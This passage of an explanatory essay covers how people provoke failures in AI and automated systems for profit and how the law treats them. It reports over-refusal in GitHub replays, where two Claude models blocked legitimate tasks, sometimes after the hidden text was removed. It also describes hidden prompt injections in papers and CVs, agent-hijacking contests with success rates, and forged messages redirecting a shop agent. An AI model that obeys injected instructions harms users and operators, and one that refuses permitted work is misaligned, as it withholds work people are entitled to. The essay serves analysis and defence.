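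Messaging a shop is free, so trying to trigger an error can be worthwhile even with a much smaller chance of success. Instead of charging for messages, the shop could limit how long a conversation goes on before an employee takes over. That would have interrupted both the hour of flattery in Britain and the 140 messages in the newsroom, but it would also interrupt customers with complicated problems.

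### Text that only the machine reads

Someone can also influence an AI system without talking to it, by hiding instructions in a document that another person will give it. The instructions may be in white text on a white page, or a doctored font may display them as harmless words. A human reader doesn't see them, but software that extracts the text passes them to the model. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

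Scientific papers provide the clearest public cases. Many reviewers now use language models, often against the rules, and an author who gets a better review may gain a publication that helps with jobs and grants. This harms authors whose papers lose out and readers who trust the result. Zhicheng Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (July 2025) listed 18 papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten simply demanded a positive review, and three supplied an outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

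These instructions did not always work. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one, the model gave the paper a very high rating with or without it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested four instructions on 100 conference submissions. The bluntest barely changed the ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer one raised the average rating by 1.91 points out of 10 for Gemini and 2.80 for DeepSeek's model. When a program rewrote the instruction up to three times in response to the reviews, Gemini and DeepSeek's model gave almost perfect scores, while GPT-5's reached only about 7. The attack fails against a system that reads the pages as images, because white text doesn't show up in them.

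Differences between models were just as large in 2026. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid a one-line demand for praise in 898 papers and gave them to 12 models to review. Of the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the demand raised about 71% to 8 or higher with Gemini 3 Flash, but under 2% with GPT-5.4.

The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used the same method to catch reviewers. They hid an instruction in every submission telling any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time when tested beforehand. The phrases exposed 795 reviews by people who had promised not to use AI, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.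 The models probably complied because a request for two odd phrases looks harmless, while a demand to ignore all instructions and praise the paper is a familiar attack. A model that resists the familiar wording may still follow a request that sounds routine.

ICML also announced that authors who use prompt injection can have their other submissions rejected too. This makes the trick not worth the risk for anyone with several papers under review. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found limited evidence that manipulation has changed any conference's official decisions.

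Job applicants have a more direct financial motive. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told the *New York Times* in 2025 that it was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Some of that text may be lists of keywords rather than instructions to the AI, and the count doesn't show how many applicants got an interview because of the hidden text.

### How often hidden instructions work on agents

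An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may take a harmful action, not just write a kind review. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, for $40,000 in prizes. In most of the tasks, which included shopping and finance, a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and then give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so a stranger planting text on a web page would usually succeed less often.

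An average over all attempts can make a system look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a separate test with very strong attacks. The last column shows the results that would be expected if each attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Success if attempts were independent |
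|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate, but each additional attempt added less, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. An operator that blocks an account after a few suspicious attempts limits the attacker to the lower success rates near the top of the table.

Safeguards around the model also help. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of a browser agent, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without them and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers wrote to it directly but did worse when attacks came through tools and outside material. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

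Real-world attacks have so far been less effective than those in contests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 hidden attacks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and replayed them against five models. Four never followed the injected instructions, and the fifth, a small and fast model, followed them in about one in five attacks. Because small models are cheap, operators tend to choose them for agents that must read every incoming message. A shop automating thousands of small refunds has the same reason to pick a weaker model.

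### Documents and photographs that mislead an assessor

A document can mislead an automated assessor without containing any instructions. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) left each paper's evidence unchanged and rewrote only its presentation, using an AI reviewer's comments as a guide. Wang and colleagues reported a 75.1% success rate and an average gain of 1.21 points out of 10. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments improved less and levelled off at a score of about 5 to 5.5. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) raised scores by changing only the figures, too slightly for a person to see.

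*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 paper by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, explained why someone might provoke such errors for money. American doctors and hospitals bill insurers using codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and insurers increasingly let software decide which bills to pay. The provider takes the scan, writes the notes and chooses the codes, so it controls the software's input and also gains from an approval. The paper showed that a small change to the pixels in a photograph of a harmless mole could make a classifier label it malignant. If an insurer paid for removals only when such a classifier labelled the mole malignant, a dishonest clinic could alter photographs to get paid for removing harmless moles.

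A clinic can also use milder methods, such as rotating the photograph, replacing a phrase in the notes with a synonym, or picking whichever of several defensible codes the software tends to approve. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that providers were already choosing codes to increase their payments, so altering an image would extend a familiar practice. They described a motive and a technical possibility but did not report an actual case of fraud.

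Insiders such as clinics have an advantage over motorists who stage a crash. A clinic submits thousands of bills and learns from each decision, so it can find out what the software accepts without doing anything suspicious. It also risks more, since a doctor who is caught could lose their licence. Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine captures it. An investigator could later compare the fingerprint with the file the insurer received. The comparison would reveal altered pixels, but not misleading billing codes or a photograph taken from a flattering angle.

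Ordinary claimants can now alter photographs too. Someone with a scratched bumper can use an image editor to turn the scratch into a deep dent, then send the picture to an insurer whose software estimates repairs from photographs. Most such cases are padded or invented claims aimed at an AI assessor. The insurer pays, or the retailer does if the picture shows a delivery that supposedly arrived broken.

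The published figures are poor. The insurer Allianz said that cases of manipulated photographs, videos and documents in its British claims rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, though that could mean an increase from 10 cases to 40. Forter, a company that sells fraud detection to retailers, estimated in late 2025 that doctored images in refund claims had increased by more than 15% since the start of that year. As with other fraud estimates, both companies counted only the fakes they noticed.

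A 2025 case in China shows how the trick can fail. A customer sent a crab seller videos of crabs that had supposedly arrived dead, but the seller noticed that the numbers of males and females differed between videos. Police found that the buyer had made the videos with AI and detained the buyer for eight days. Software that pays small refunds automatically would have to tell male crabs from female ones to notice the discrepancy.

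An insurer can require claimants to take photos through its own app, which makes it harder to submit an edited file, and can send someone to inspect expensive damage. These checks make honest claimants wait longer, and those who have already repaired the car or thrown away the broken goods may be unable to comply.

### Agents that spend their users' money

Companies now sell personal agents that can make purchases through their users' accounts. When a shop's chatbot fails, its operator, who chose the software, bears most of the loss. When a personal agent makes a mistaken purchase, the money comes out of the user's account, and the user may have to persuade the agent's operator, the card company or the seller to return it.

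The attacker's potential profit also changes, because one planted text can affect many agents. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a product page and a hidden instruction works on 0.5% of them, or 50 agents. If each can spend $1,000, the attacker collects $50,000. With a limit of $50 per agent, he collects $2,500. A success rate that seems low to a single user can still be profitable for an attacker, so the spending limit matters as much as the model's resistance.

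It also matters whether software enforces a spending limit or the agent has only been told about it. In an Anthropic trial in which AI agents traded belongings for their users, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls because its user had told it to buy one thing for under $5. If such a limit exists only as an instruction, a later message can contradict it, as the forged board minutes contradicted Claudius's duty to make a profit. If the payment software blocks anything above $5, the seller can't get around the limit by persuading the agent.

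A limit on each purchase is not enough by itself. If an agent can make N purchases of up to c each before a person looks at the account, and the balance is B, the most it can spend is

the smaller of B and N × c.

Thirteen purchases could empty a $1,000 account even with an $80 limit per purchase. A cap on total daily spending would prevent that. The PlayStation bought in the newsroom cost several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit wasn't enforced.

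Neither kind of limit covers goods that an agent gives away. In its own office, Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make each purchase, but customers could still talk the prices down. A checkout that blocked sales below cost would have stopped most of those losses, whatever Claudius had promised. The British shop's checkout did something similar when it rejected the invented code. If Freysa's software had capped withdrawals at $1,000, the final $444 message would have needed a 44% chance of success to be worth sending.

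Agents can also be limited to sellers the user has approved, or required to ask before paying a new one. The user should see the payee and amount as the payment system records them, because the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest had to leave no sign in the agent's own summary. A second AI is a less dependable check, especially if it runs on the same model, as Seymour Cash did.

All of these safeguards also burden honest users. A person who has to confirm every purchase may save little effort by using an agent, and will probably stop reading the confirmations after a few dozen. Models can also refuse too readily. In the GitHub replays, two Claude models returned no answer in 16 and 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the legitimate task along with the attack. In a few of those cases, they still refused after the researchers had removed the hidden text. For small purchases from familiar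 sellers, it may be cheaper to let the agent buy without confirmation up to a daily limit and accept an occasional loss.

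## Where exploiting a machine becomes fraud

The penalty F in the break-even formula depends on the law, and so does the operator's right to refuse payment once it knows what happened. If a triggerer has done nothing unlawful and the operator still has to pay him, he won't be deterred even if he is certain to be detected.

People who exploit automated systems tend to argue in their defense that they broke no rule, that a machine can't be deceived, or that the system allowed what they did. The Wuhan case ended with a police penalty, so it settles little about these arguments. Courts have dealt with them mainly in cases about trading programs and crashes staged with human drivers.

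### "I broke no rule"

Traffic rules exist to prevent crashes and don't give anyone permission to cause one on purpose. A driver who argues that he did only what traffic law permitted may be right about that, but he can still be liable for the crash.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1999 that driving which outwardly follows the rules can still be the crime of dangerous interference with road traffic if the driver intends to cause a collision. For example, it is unlawful to stop at a yellow light so that the car behind runs into you, even though stopping there is normally lawful.

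How well the claimant drove matters even less in a fraud case, because the offence is the false claim. Prosecutors in New Orleans charged mail and wire fraud, which require a scheme to get money by deception. A claimant who arranges a crash and reports it as an accident has deceived the insurer, even if he signalled and kept to the speed limit. If he had told the truth, the operator could have refused to pay because he chose to be hit.

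The other side still has to prove what he intended, usually from his conduct. A single hard brake is almost no evidence of intent, but tailing robotaxis and then crashing into two of them in the same way within a fortnight is much harder to explain innocently, as is texting a lawyer about the next "catch". Prosecutors must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, while an operator resisting a civil claim generally has to show only that fraud is more likely than not.

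A driver who copied Acero's rule-abiding attacker could therefore still be convicted of fraud. The manoeuvre alone might look innocent, but a court can also consider why he made it. If he used a program like Acero to plan the crash, his computer may hold thousands of simulated attempts, which would be strong evidence of intent.

The argument does hold for someone who causes no crash and files no claim, such as the impatient commuter who cuts in front of Waymos. As long as he stays within the rules, he owes the company nothing.

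### "A machine cannot be deceived"

Fraud traditionally means getting someone to believe something false and act on it. Some argue that nobody can defraud a program, because it has no beliefs. Some legislatures have changed the law to cover machines. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to any system designed to respond to communications, with or without human involvement. Germany, where ordinary fraud requires that a person be deceived, added a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986. In both countries, a lie typed into a refund system can be a crime even if no employee reads it.

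In cases about trading programs, courts have focused less on what a machine can believe than on whether the signal it received was false. Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, won their case because their signals were genuine. In 2007 and 2008 they traded against a pricing program run by Timber Hill, part of the American brokerage Interactive Brokers. They had noticed that the program moved its prices for thinly traded shares by the same step after every trade, however small.

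An invented example shows why that was a costly flaw. Suppose the program sells a share at 100 kroner and buys it at 98, and raises both prices by 1 krone after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100. He then buys 10 more shares five times, at prices rising from 101 to 105. He has now spent 105,150 kroner on 1,050 shares, and the program will buy at 104. He sells everything for 109,200 kroner and gains 4,050. Without the five small purchases, he would have sold at 99 and lost 1,000.

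An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Each purchase was a real trade that they had to pay for, and they could have lost money if somebody else had moved the price first. Timber Hill's own program had chosen the new prices. The case still seems to have been close, since the lower court convicted them and the small purchases had little purpose except to move the price.

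Spoofing looks similar but involves a false signal. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see demand or supply that doesn't exist. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, made about $1.4 million this way in less than three months in 2011. His software placed a small order to sell slightly above the market price, followed by large orders to buy. Other traders, many of them using programs, took the large orders as a sign of rising demand and raised their prices. Once the small order was filled, the software cancelled the large ones, usually within a fraction of a second, and did the same in the other direction.

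Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone could have accepted them while they were open. But on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange about 36% of his small orders went through, compared with 0.08% of his large ones, and his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders as a decoy. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, expects courts to keep supporting spoofing prosecutions, even though they have become warier of new theories of fraud.

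The same distinction applies to chatbots and agents, though less neatly. A doctored photograph of a dented bumper is plainly a false signal. The forged board minutes that the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporter gave to the shop agent would have been one too if the newsroom had not had permission to experiment. A hidden line reading "approve this refund" is harder to classify, because an instruction is neither true nor false. It becomes a false statement if it is presented as coming from the shop's manager. Without that false claim, laws against computer misuse might still cover the instruction, depending on what kind of input the sender had permission to give.

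### "The system allowed it"

Defendants in cryptocurrency cases have had the most success with this argument. They often use the slogan "code is law", meaning that a program's code is the complete set of rules, so anything it permits is legitimate.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, an automated platform on which people traded a token called MNGO and borrowed against their positions. According to WilmerHale, he opened two accounts and took opposite sides of a bet on MNGO's price. He then bought large amounts of the token on three other exchanges, which raised the price and made one of his positions very valuable on paper, and he borrowed against it. When he sold the tokens, the price fell and the other position became valuable, so he borrowed against that too. By the end he had borrowed practically everything on the platform.

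A New York jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set all three convictions aside. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. The platform had no terms of service, did not require borrowers to promise repayment and measured the value of the collateral itself. He found that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong place, since too little of the conduct was connected to New York.

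The judge also found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. WilmerHale points out that Mango's code could define what borrowing on Mango involved, but was irrelevant to whether he could lawfully push up prices on three other exchanges. The argument that the system allowed his actions therefore protected him only for what he did on Mango.

Prosecutors have appealed. In a December 2025 brief, reported in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that the word "borrow" conveys an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare the platform's algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans, and add that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it. The comparison matters beyond cryptocurrency because, if lying to a bank's loan software is fraud,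 the operator of a refund agent would expect the same protection.

The acquittal apparently still stood in November 2026, when another judge in the same court drew on it in the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. The brothers had made about $25 million in 12 seconds from automated traders called "sandwich bots" on Ethereum, a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in blocks. When such a bot detects that somebody is about to buy a token, it buys first, then sells right after the other purchase has pushed the price up. The other buyer pays more as a result.

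Computers called validators take turns adding blocks to Ethereum, and most of them use software called MEV-Boost to get blocks from specialist builders. A relay stands between the two. It keeps a block's contents hidden until the validator signs a summary of the block, called a header, so that the validator can't look at other people's trades and rearrange them. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes how the brothers got round this in April 2023:

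1. They placed eight bait transactions that appeared to offer the bots a profitable sandwich.
2. The bots arranged their own trades around the bait, and a builder put everything into a block.
3. A validator belonging to the brothers signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero.
4. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents.
5. The brothers replaced the bait with trades of their own.

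DL News' *Court dispatch* explains that the brothers used a set of purchases as bait, then turned them into sales. This left the bots holding tokens that hardly anyone wanted to buy. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* reports that prosecutors called this a bait and switch, while the defence told the jury it was "like stealing a base in baseball". The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers.

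Clarke considered two possible lies, one in the transactions and one in the false header fields. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found no misrepresentation in the transactions, which the brothers had not placed on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. Wire fraud requires a material falsehood, meaning one capable of influencing a decision, and she found that the false header fields had no effect on the relay because it never read them.

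This reasoning does little to support the claim that a machine can't be deceived, because Clarke judged the false fields by their effect on software. If the relay had read them and released the block because of what they contained, the case against the brothers would have been much stronger.

Careless software can therefore protect the person who exploits it. This relay did not check the fields. A proper check would have stopped it from releasing the block, and even a poor one might have provided a victim for a fraud charge. Language models differ because they process all the text they receive, so a lie anywhere in it may change the answer. An operator could test whether a lie mattered by replaying the conversation several times without it. If the model still approves the refund most of the time, the lie probably made little difference.

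Clarke also had to decide whether Ethereum had rules for the brothers to break. It fines validators who sign conflicting blocks, and the brothers had incurred this penalty. At a hearing earlier in 2026, she asked whether the penalty worked like a rule, and a defence lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive". Prosecutors cited MEV-Boost's written specifications, under which the software was meant to stop validators from modifying blocks. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Clarke accepted in her ruling that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of that design. But she did not consider this fraud, and described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

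Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency think tank that supported the brothers, had argued in a brief to the court that prosecutors were inventing a duty to be an "honest validator". It invoked the long-standing principle that some harms are not legal injuries. For example, a baker who opens across the street from a rival and takes half of the rival's customers does real damage, but the rival can't sue. Coin Center also argued that people need fair notice of what is criminal. Both arguments are stronger on a network without terms than they would be for a customer who had accepted a shop's terms before using its chatbot.

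The Peraire-Bueno brothers' acquittal is probably final. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal that follows a hung jury, because a reversal would mean a second trial. They can appeal in Eisenberg's case because a reversal on wire fraud would restore the jury's verdict. The appeals court could therefore weaken the reasoning that Clarke relied on without affecting the brothers' acquittal.

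Neither ruling makes such schemes legal in general. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral, or "even whether it violated uncharged crimes". An operator can remove much of the defence by publishing terms that forbid false information and by checking the information it cares about.

### When a bargain rests on a mistake

An operator that can't prove a crime may still be able to cancel the deal under the doctrine of unilateral mistake. In English and Singaporean law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. The rule is broader in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, the mistaken party may be able to cancel if the other had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it. Someone who deliberately triggers an AI's error fits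 that description well.

Singapore's courts applied this doctrine in a case from the early days of online shopping. A seller's website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six people ordered 1,606 of them. The website confirmed the orders automatically. The courts found that the buyers had known the price was a mistake and held that the seller didn't have to deliver. The buyers had done nothing to cause the error, so an operator doesn't need to prove triggering to use this defence. It would probably work against the customer who realizes that a $400 jacket can't cost $40, and against anyone who tried to enforce the sale of a one-dollar car.

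*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, raised a harder question because programs made the trades on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and the exchange ran short of orders. Quoine's system then began to close some customers' positions by buying ether at any available price. The only sell orders left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin before anyone noticed.

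Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued. Since neither program could know anything, the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known. It asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known or expected that only somebody making a mistake would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and had meant to profit from that. He had chosen the price as a fallback for when his program lacked market data, and the court accepted that he had not foreseen Quoine's failure. B2C2 won its contract claim by four judges to one.

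The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. That trader would have realized at once that something had gone wrong. His approach would protect operators better but make automated trades less certain, since a trader could later lose a very good price because it looked too good.

A triggerer loses under either approach if the operator can prove what the triggerer knew, because he chooses his words or sets his program's prices in expectation of the error. The majority's approach becomes difficult to apply when a program learns its own strategy. For example, a user might tell an agent to buy cheaply, and the agent might discover by trial and error that a strange phrase makes a shop's chatbot cut its prices. Neither the agent's programmer nor the user would have known about the phrase. The programs in *Quoine* did only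 what their programmers had specified, so the decision doesn't settle whose knowledge would count in such a case.

The law treats a customer who believes a machine very differently from one who exploits it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told him, and that the correct policy was on another page of its website.

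In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its chatbot and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since he had no reason to trust one page of the website over another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A customer who already knew the real policy could not honestly have won with the same transcript, because he would not have relied on the answer. But he could lie about having relied on it, and his messages might look exactly like Moffatt's. An airline is unlikely to spend much investigating a C$650 claim. A rule that made the dishonest customer's claim easier to reject, such as requiring customers to check every answer against the written policy, would also have defeated Moffatt's.

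### Where the line falls

These cases come from several countries and areas of law, but they support a fairly clear line. A person risks a fraud conviction when he gives a machine or an insurer a false signal that matters to what it does. If he sends no false signal but knows the other side is making a mistake, he may lose the bargain, though he is less likely to face prison. If he believes the machine's output and reasonably acts on it, the operator may have to compensate him.

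Plenty of profitable conduct remains lawful. At least in Norway, a trader can study how a program reacts and trade against it with real orders. A customer can politely ask a chatbot for a discount many times, in different words, and keep whatever the shop could plausibly have meant to give. A company can keep an extraordinary price that its own program obtained, if nobody planned for the other side's mistake. Someone might also provoke a failure and sue over it, or bet on a fall in the operator's share price.

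Operators can't rely on penalties to stop lawful exploitation, so they have to change the system or accept the losses. In the Norwegian example, the pricing program could move its prices in proportion to the size of each trade. If a purchase of 1,000 shares still raised the price by 1 krone, a purchase of 10 would raise it by a hundredth of a krone. The trader would then lose about 1,050 kroner on the same series of trades instead of gaining 4,050.

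## Provoking a failure in order to sue or sell short

Someone who provokes and records an AI failure can profit without a refund, discount or insurance payment. They can use the record in a lawsuit, or bet on a fall in the company's share price and then publish the record. Either way, they profit from the evidence of failure. An operator can investigate a refund claim before paying it, but rejecting a claim doesn't stop a lawsuit, and the operator can't control what investors do.

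### Testers and professional plaintiffs

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing a real injury that the defendant caused. People who seek out an injury so they can sue have had mixed success.

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a fair-housing group near Richmond, Virginia, had sent two employees to ask the same landlord about apartments, though neither wanted to rent one. The landlord told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no vacancies, and told Kent Willis, who was white, that it had some. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue as a "tester", even though she had expected a lie, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. Willis couldn't sue on that ground because the landlord had told him the truth.

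The case also shows why testers are useful. According to Quimbee's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, Paul Coles asked about renting an apartment and was told there were none. He had no way of knowing that the landlord was giving white applicants a different answer, and it took a matched pair of testers to find out.

A federal law lets people collect at least $500 for each automated call made to their mobile phone without consent, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Melody Stoops, who lived in Pennsylvania, bought about 40 prepaid phones so that she could receive such calls and sue (ZwillGen, 2016). She chose Florida numbers because she expected people there to be behind on their debts, so that lenders would be calling the numbers' previous owners. According to Olshan's *Professional Plaintiff Lacks Standing To Maintain TCPA Suit*, one phone received twelve calls from the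 bank Wells Fargo for a customer named Pereira. Those calls alone could have been worth $6,000 to $18,000.

Stoops lost in 2016. The law protects people from nuisance and invasion of privacy, and the judge found that she had suffered neither, because she had bought the phones in order to receive the calls. The judge called the case "unique" because Stoops admitted that she filed such suits "as a business", according to Burr & Forman's *District Court Holds Professional Plaintiff Lacks Article III Standing* (2016). A plaintiff who had only three phones and did not admit this motive might have won.

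Stoops didn't make the bank's dialling system go wrong, since it would have called those numbers whoever owned them, and Coleman didn't make the landlord lie. The cases differ because the two laws protect different interests. A lie about vacancies violates the listener's right to the truth even if the listener doesn't want an apartment, but a call harms only someone who doesn't want it.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) also limits when plaintiffs can sue over costs they impose on themselves. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the US government would intercept their conversations with people abroad, and some had paid to travel and meet those people in person. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this spending didn't give them standing because they couldn't show that the surveillance they were trying to avoid was imminent. By the same reasoning, someone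 who pays a consultant to look for faults in a chatbot probably can't sue over the consultant's bill.

The Supreme Court had a chance in 2023 to clarify whether testers have standing to sue. Deborah Laufer had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites lacked information for disabled guests, although she had no plans to stay at them. She dropped her claims before the Court ruled, and it dismissed the case without deciding the question.

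### Opening a chat window in order to sue

The largest group of suits by people who seek out chatbots concerns recording. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from 1967, allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Many shops have an outside company run the chat feature on their websites, and that company also receives whatever visitors type. Plaintiffs argue that the company is eavesdropping and that the shop is helping it. The chatbot hasn't made an error in these cases, so they aren't triggering in the strict sense, but someone who had provoked an error would make money the same way, by suing for damages.

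A handful of testers brought most of the first round of cases, according to the law-firm blog Inside Class Actions. By May 2023, most of the courts that had considered such claims had rejected them. In one case against a jeweller, the company had no record that the plaintiff had ever used its chat feature, and she didn't claim to have disclosed anything sensitive (Inside Class Actions, *A Closer Look*, 2023). Judges later dismissed similar suits against the fitness company Tonal and the grocery chain Kroger. But *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation* (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025) found that early rulings still varied because appeals courts had given little guidance.

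A 2025 case over website tracking dealt more directly with the plaintiff's motives. Rebeka Rodriguez, a self-described tester, ran a search on the car-sales site Autotrader and sued because a tracking tool had recorded it. In March the judge dismissed one of her claims and asked both sides whether she had standing to bring the other, which he dismissed in April. According to Duane Morris' *California Court Sua Sponte Dismisses CIPA Class Action For Lack Of Standing*, he reasoned that someone who seeks out privacy violations has no expectation of privacy on the site and so suffers no injury.

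Another federal judge in California dismissed a tracking suit against the shoe company Converse later that year, holding that the plaintiff hadn't shown the injury needed to sue in federal court, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Dismisses "Trap and Trace" Lawsuit for Plaintiff's Lack of Injury* (2025). Such rulings may move these suits to California's own courts, which aren't bound by the federal injury requirement.

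A weak claim can still make money. If a retailer would spend $50,000 in legal fees to defeat a suit and the plaintiff offers to settle for $10,000, settling is cheaper even if the retailer is certain to win. A plaintiff who sends 100 such demands and settles with 20 companies collects $200,000, and most of the work is typing messages to chatbots. A retailer known for fighting these suits may receive fewer demands, but it has to pay for the first few fights to build that reputation. An insurer faces the same problem when it commits to audits that each lose money.

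The jeweller's case suggests that courts could screen plaintiffs more fairly by asking whether they used the chat and what they disclosed than by asking about their motives. Someone who told a pharmacy's chatbot about an illness would pass this test, but someone who only typed "hello" would not. A rule against testers is riskier for honest people, since a customer who has complained about privacy before may look like a professional plaintiff.

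### The *New York Times* and the "hired gun"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their AI systems. As evidence, it filed 100 examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 producing long passages of its journalism. Two months later, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said that a "hired gun" had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug, as HITB's *OpenAI accuses NYT of hacking ChatGPT to set up copyright suit* reports. It didn't name this person or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

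The Times called the charge "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had only given the model the first few words or sentences of its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). A language model continues text, so if it has memorised an article, giving it the opening is a natural way to get the rest. News sites often show that opening to people who haven't paid. Both accounts could be true, since a simple prompt might work only once in several hundred attempts.

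In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let much of the case go ahead, including a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to copying by their users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied partly on the newspaper's examples, which ran to more than 100 pages and helped make it plausible that ordinary users were getting copied text too. He only had to decide whether the allegations were plausible at that stage, so he didn't settle whether the prompting had been fair.

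That claim later failed for an unrelated reason. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court narrowed when a company is liable for its users' copying. The publishers then dropped their claims that the companies had materially contributed to users' infringement, and Stein permanently dismissed those claims in August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

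The main remaining dispute is over the companies' own copying, including the copying of articles to train the models. If a model can reproduce an article, its training data almost certainly included a copy, which OpenAI made before anyone typed a prompt. The prompted examples are therefore evidence of the alleged wrong, much as Coleman's visit was evidence of how the landlord treated Black applicants, and the "hacking" charge does little to rebut that evidence.

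It matters more to the question of harm. A newspaper loses few readers to a chatbot that recites its articles only under unusual pressure. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives the results of several tests:

| Test | Size | Copying found |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| OpenAI's expert asks about 710 articles | More than 68,000 answers | None |
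| OpenAI's expert tries to force copying of 19 articles | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' experts try to force copying | More than 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of articles, and under 4.4% of each on average |

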